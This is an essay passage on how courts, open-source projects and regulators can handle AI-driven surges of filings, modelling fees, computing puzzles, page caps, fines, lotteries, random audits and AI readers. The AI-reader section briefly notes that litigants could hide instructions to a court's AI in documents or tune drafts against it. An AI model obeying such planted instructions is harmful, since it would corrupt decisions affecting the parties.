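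The charge makes the firms pay for the reading they cause, but one side may not be able to afford it. If the court waives the charge only for a poor litigant, each of that litigant's pages costs $5 while each of the opponent's costs $105, and the poor litigant wins 95 per cent of the time if they have time to write them all. Without a waiver, a homeowner with $1,000 can file fewer than ten pages. Giving everyone perhaps 50 free pages and charging for the rest would avoid both problems.

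### Charges paid in computing time

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a similar charge for email in 1992. The sender's computer would have to solve a small puzzle for each message, and the recipient's computer could check the answer almost instantly. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice, but sending millions of advertisements would become expensive.

In the model, a computing puzzle that costs $100 a page to solve reduces the number of pages to 476, just as a fee does. But the $47,600 goes to computing instead of to the court, which must still spend another $47,600 reading the pages. The puzzle therefore wastes almost twice as much as a fee, and makes sense mainly where collecting money is impractical, as it was for email between strangers.

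Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in 2004 that no single level of puzzle difficulty would work. Spammers could use hijacked computers, so a puzzle hard enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate senders. The same objection applies to lawsuits and public comments, where a company can buy computing more cheaply than an individual. Puzzles would also need to become harder as computing became cheaper.

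### Limits on pages, submissions and spending

A page limit works well when both sides have the same costs. If A and B may file 50 pages each, the judge reads 100 pages, the same as before AI. The firms may also save nearly all of the $50,000, depending on what else they can buy. If they pay for a hundred drafts of each page and file only the best, they could spend as much as before, but the court's reading would still cost only $10,000.

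When costs are unequal, a limit can raise total spending. Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed this for lobbying in *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), using an all-pay auction. In the earlier example, A pays $50 a page, B pays $500, and the side with more pages always wins. With no limit, B usually files nothing because A can easily outdo it, and together they spend $10,000 on average. If the court limits each side to 99 pages, B can match A by filing 99 pages for $49,500, which gives it an even chance of winning $100,000. Both firms therefore file the maximum and spend $54,450 in total. The average combined number of pages also rises, from 110 to 198.

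The limit would have to be 18 pages or fewer to bring total spending below $10,000. In the lottery version of the contest, a 50-page limit cuts the total length from 182 pages to 100 but raises spending from about $16,500 to $27,500. In both versions, the limit stops A from overwhelming B, so B fights harder. This could be good in a lawsuit if B is in the right, but it is harder to defend in lobbying if it only changes which industry gets a favour.

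A limit on each person's submissions, like the NIH cap on grant applications, does not limit how many people submit. After a steep rise in AI-assisted code, curl allowed each contributor only two open proposals at a time. Apple has also limited how many bug reports each researcher can submit, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *Apple Caps Bug Bounty Program After AI Floods It With Fake Bugs* (Mitchell, 2026). Such limits are weak where anyone can open another account. Courts can enforce them better because they know who is filing.

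In November 2026, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal told its clerk to reject any further filings from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing signed them. *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (Hill, 2026) reports that the man had submitted more than 70 documents to a lower court since April 2025. Requiring a signature makes each filing take effort again, because a lawyer has to read it and answer for it. This seems a reasonable response to one person's conduct, but a general rule would exclude people like Nan Zhong, who could not find a lawyer to take his case.

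Reviewers can also ask writers to do more of the work. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* tells reporters to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-written explanations. Each report then takes more effort to write and less time to read, though the policy relies on reporters to cooperate.

Since 26 October 2026, the project has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that this does not reduce the work per report and will give attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The team considered dismissing every low-severity report but decided against it because reporters can appeal, and another body would then list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities anyway.

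### Penalties for false filings

One advantage of penalties is that careful people don't pay them. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed 712 court decisions worldwide about AI-invented material, roughly 90 per cent of them from 2025. In April 2025, a New York judge described fines of $1,500 to $5,000 as typical. By December, an Oregon court had imposed a $15,500 penalty, and an Illinois law firm and one of its partners had to pay a total of $59,500 to the opposing firm that found their false citations.

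To see why small fines may not work, suppose that checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour. An unchecked brief has a 10 per cent chance of containing an invented case, and someone notices half the time. A $5,000 fine then costs a careless lawyer $250 on average, which is much less than the $900 cost of checking. The fine would have to exceed $18,000 to make checking worthwhile. (The figures are illustrative, and lawyers also care about their reputations.)

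Charlotin was adding two or three cases a day in September 2025 and five or six by December, even as fines were rising. AI use was also growing and opponents had more reason to look for mistakes, so the increase does not prove that the fines failed. To tell whether they did, researchers would need to know the share of AI-assisted filings that cite invented cases.

Paying the opponent for the time it spends finding errors gives it a reason to do work the judge would otherwise have to do. But judges still have to decide the penalty. One magistrate judge in New York had to research the law on AI misconduct even though the motion itself concerned a routine procedural question.

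Penalties work less well against people who are anonymous or have no money. LWN reports that when curl required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, the rule worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Even perfect enforcement would leave the problem of accurate but excessive filings, since a judge still has to read a 5,000-page submission that contains no false citations.

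*UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that the former lord chancellor Robert Buckland wants judges to use costs orders against such litigation. In the earlier models, general fee shifting raises spending by litigants who stay in court, so a penalty aimed at particular filings seems safer.

### Lotteries and random checks

An agency could award a licence by drawing lots among acceptable applications. Applicants would gain nothing from writing extra pages, and officials would have little to read. But a lottery attracts more applicants. With a $100,000 licence and an entry cost of $100, firms would keep applying until there were 1,000 of them, compared with 31 in the contest. Together they would spend $100,000 on entry, the full value of the licence. A lottery therefore needs a limit on who can apply and a reliable way to stop people from entering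 twice. Lotteries are better suited to choosing among equally good grant proposals than to deciding lawsuits, where one side may be right.

Random checks are more useful for courts. Abramowicz cites the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend's suggestion that agencies check a random sample of the claims that companies file in bulk, since defendants often don't raise the defences they have. In the earlier example, a debt collector brings in $1,400 on average from each lawsuit. If an agency checked one claim in 20, a penalty of about $27,000 for each baseless claim it caught would remove the profit from filing them.

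### Judges who find the facts themselves

If judges gather evidence themselves, the parties have less to gain from filing more pages. Abramowicz describes an experimental court that handled disputes about housing conditions using independent inspections by non-lawyers and hearings before a judge. Curl and colleagues point out that federal judges can already appoint a "special master", a neutral person who manages a complicated part of a case, such as the exchange of documents.

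Suppose a court sends a neutral inspector to every property dispute. After the parties have filed, it picks one case in ten at random and reads the files in that case. It decides the other nine on the inspector's report alone. Pages now matter only one time in ten, so A and B spend $5,000 instead of $50,000 and file 1,000 pages instead of 10,000. Because the court reads them only a tenth of the time, its reading cost averages $10,000 a case. This is a hundredfold drop, enough to cancel the whole effect of AI, although the court also has to pay the inspector.

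The weakness is that an inspector can make mistakes that the parties would have caught. Abramowicz notes that such courts depend heavily on the judge's legal knowledge and good faith. They suit disputes about a leaking roof better than disputes about what a contract means.

Abramowicz thinks the case for judge-led procedures is strongest when litigation is expensive, because these procedures save the parties money. The reading-cost formula gives a reason to want them when litigation is cheap too, because when arguments are cheap to produce, the main burden is the attention they require from the judge.

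### AI that reads for the court

If AI reduced the cost of reading a page from $100 to $1, the court could again read 10,000 pages for $10,000. But some of the work will not become a hundred times cheaper, because a person still has to understand the dispute and take responsibility for the decision.

According to Schneier on Security, Brazil's courts began using AI to sort cases and then received a growing number of cases filed with AI help. Curl and colleagues cite an early report that AI was helping those courts decide cases faster. People were getting access to chatbots anyway, so the courts' use of AI may not have caused the increase in filings.

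In the basic model, the parties ignore k, so cheaper reading would not lead them to file more pages. But it could lead them to file more by shortening the queue. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $100,000 in five years is worth about $62,000 today, while $100,000 in six months is worth about $95,000. Cutting the wait that much would raise the present value of winning by about half, so the parties would spend more and bring more cases.

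An AI reader could also remove a useful limit on effort. If a judge stops paying attention after 100 pages, the parties have no reason to write more. In the earlier example where the hundredth page adds almost nothing, they spend about $1,000 in total at $5 a page. An AI reader that gives weight to every page would bring back the contest in which they spend $50,000.

Litigants may also learn to write for the court's AI. In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model, the contest resembles a lottery only because the parties don't know the judge's prior belief. If both sides can run the court's AI, they can test thousands of drafts and keep the one it rates most convincing. The result becomes more predictable and the contest moves towards an all-pay auction, in which equal rivals spend $100,000 instead of $50,000. A dishonest litigant could also hide instructions to the AI in a document. Courts can reduce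 these risks by using AI only to sort and summarise, but a summary that omits the decisive fact can still change the verdict.

Curl and colleagues oppose replacing human judges and argue that courts should adopt AI deliberately, not because a surge in filings forces them to. They are more open to AI arbitration for people who freely choose it. A consumer facing an automated debt claim might prefer a quick decision to years of waiting. Federal judges who expect more pro se cases are urging courts to redesign case management instead of restricting access, according to ACEDS's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management*.

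### Rules that depend on lawsuits being expensive

Abramowicz argues that many legal rules make sense only because lawsuits are expensive, although judges and legislators seldom say so. Courts enforce standard contracts that consumers haven't read, partly because examining each clause for fairness would cost too much. The high cost of suing also helps justify arbitration. In 2007 and 2009, the US Supreme Court made it easier to dismiss a lawsuit before the parties exchange evidence, and many commentators thought the Court wanted to reduce frivolous litigation.

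The right size for some penalties also depends on how often they are enforced. Suppose each copyright violation does $100 of harm, but the owner can afford to sue only one violator in 50. Damages of $5,000 produce an average penalty of $100 per violation, equal to the harm. If AI lets the owner sue half of the violators, the average penalty rises to $2,500. Abramowicz sees a similar danger in criminal law, where legislatures have set long sentences partly to help prosecutors obtain guilty pleas. Prosecutors who can prepare more trials could insist on sentences that the legislature never expected people to serve.

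A few rules adjust by themselves when the cost of litigation changes, such as the one that requires discovery to be proportional to the needs of the case. Abramowicz wants judges to state when a ruling depends on that cost, so that later judges can reconsider the ruling when the cost changes.

Abramowicz suggests that cheaper litigation could justify letting more claims proceed and replacing some rigid rules with flexible standards. This makes sense if judges become more productive along with lawyers. If only the parties' costs fall, early dismissal saves defendants less money but saves courts more time, so making dismissal harder could make the backlog much worse. In either case, penalties designed for rare enforcement need to be reviewed.

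### Published records of how companies handle disputes

Courts and regulators would have less to read if companies wrongly rejected fewer claims. Hoffman doubts that concern for their reputation will make companies do this, because an insurer or a landlord with 30,000 flats hardly notices one unhappy customer, and fake reviews have made online ratings less reliable. The proposal is to make insurers publish how many claims they deny, why, and how appeals turn out. Hoffman considers this the most politically realistic option because state insurance commissioners already collect information from insurers.

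Hoffman became interested in such data after trying to find out who gained from a 2018 Supreme Court decision that let employers use arbitration agreements to block class actions. Insurers' prices for covering employment claims might have shown who gained, but the necessary figures were not public.

Hoffman also suggests a state agency that would audit how difficult companies make it to complain. The agency would certify that a company answers calls within a set time, gives reasons for denials and makes its appeals process easy to find, but it would not decide whether a denial was right. Hoffman compares this to kosher certification, where an inspector checks how a product was made, not whether it tastes good.

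With published data, one investigation could replace thousands of separate arguments, but appeal results alone could be misleading because the few patients who appeal a denial may have unusually strong cases. A company could also improve its figures by settling with anyone who appeals while continuing to deny everyone else. Regulators could avoid both problems by reviewing a random sample of denials. A sample of 400 would be enough to estimate an insurer's error rate to within about five percentage points. At $200 a file, the review would cost $80,000, however many letters customers and companies send each other.
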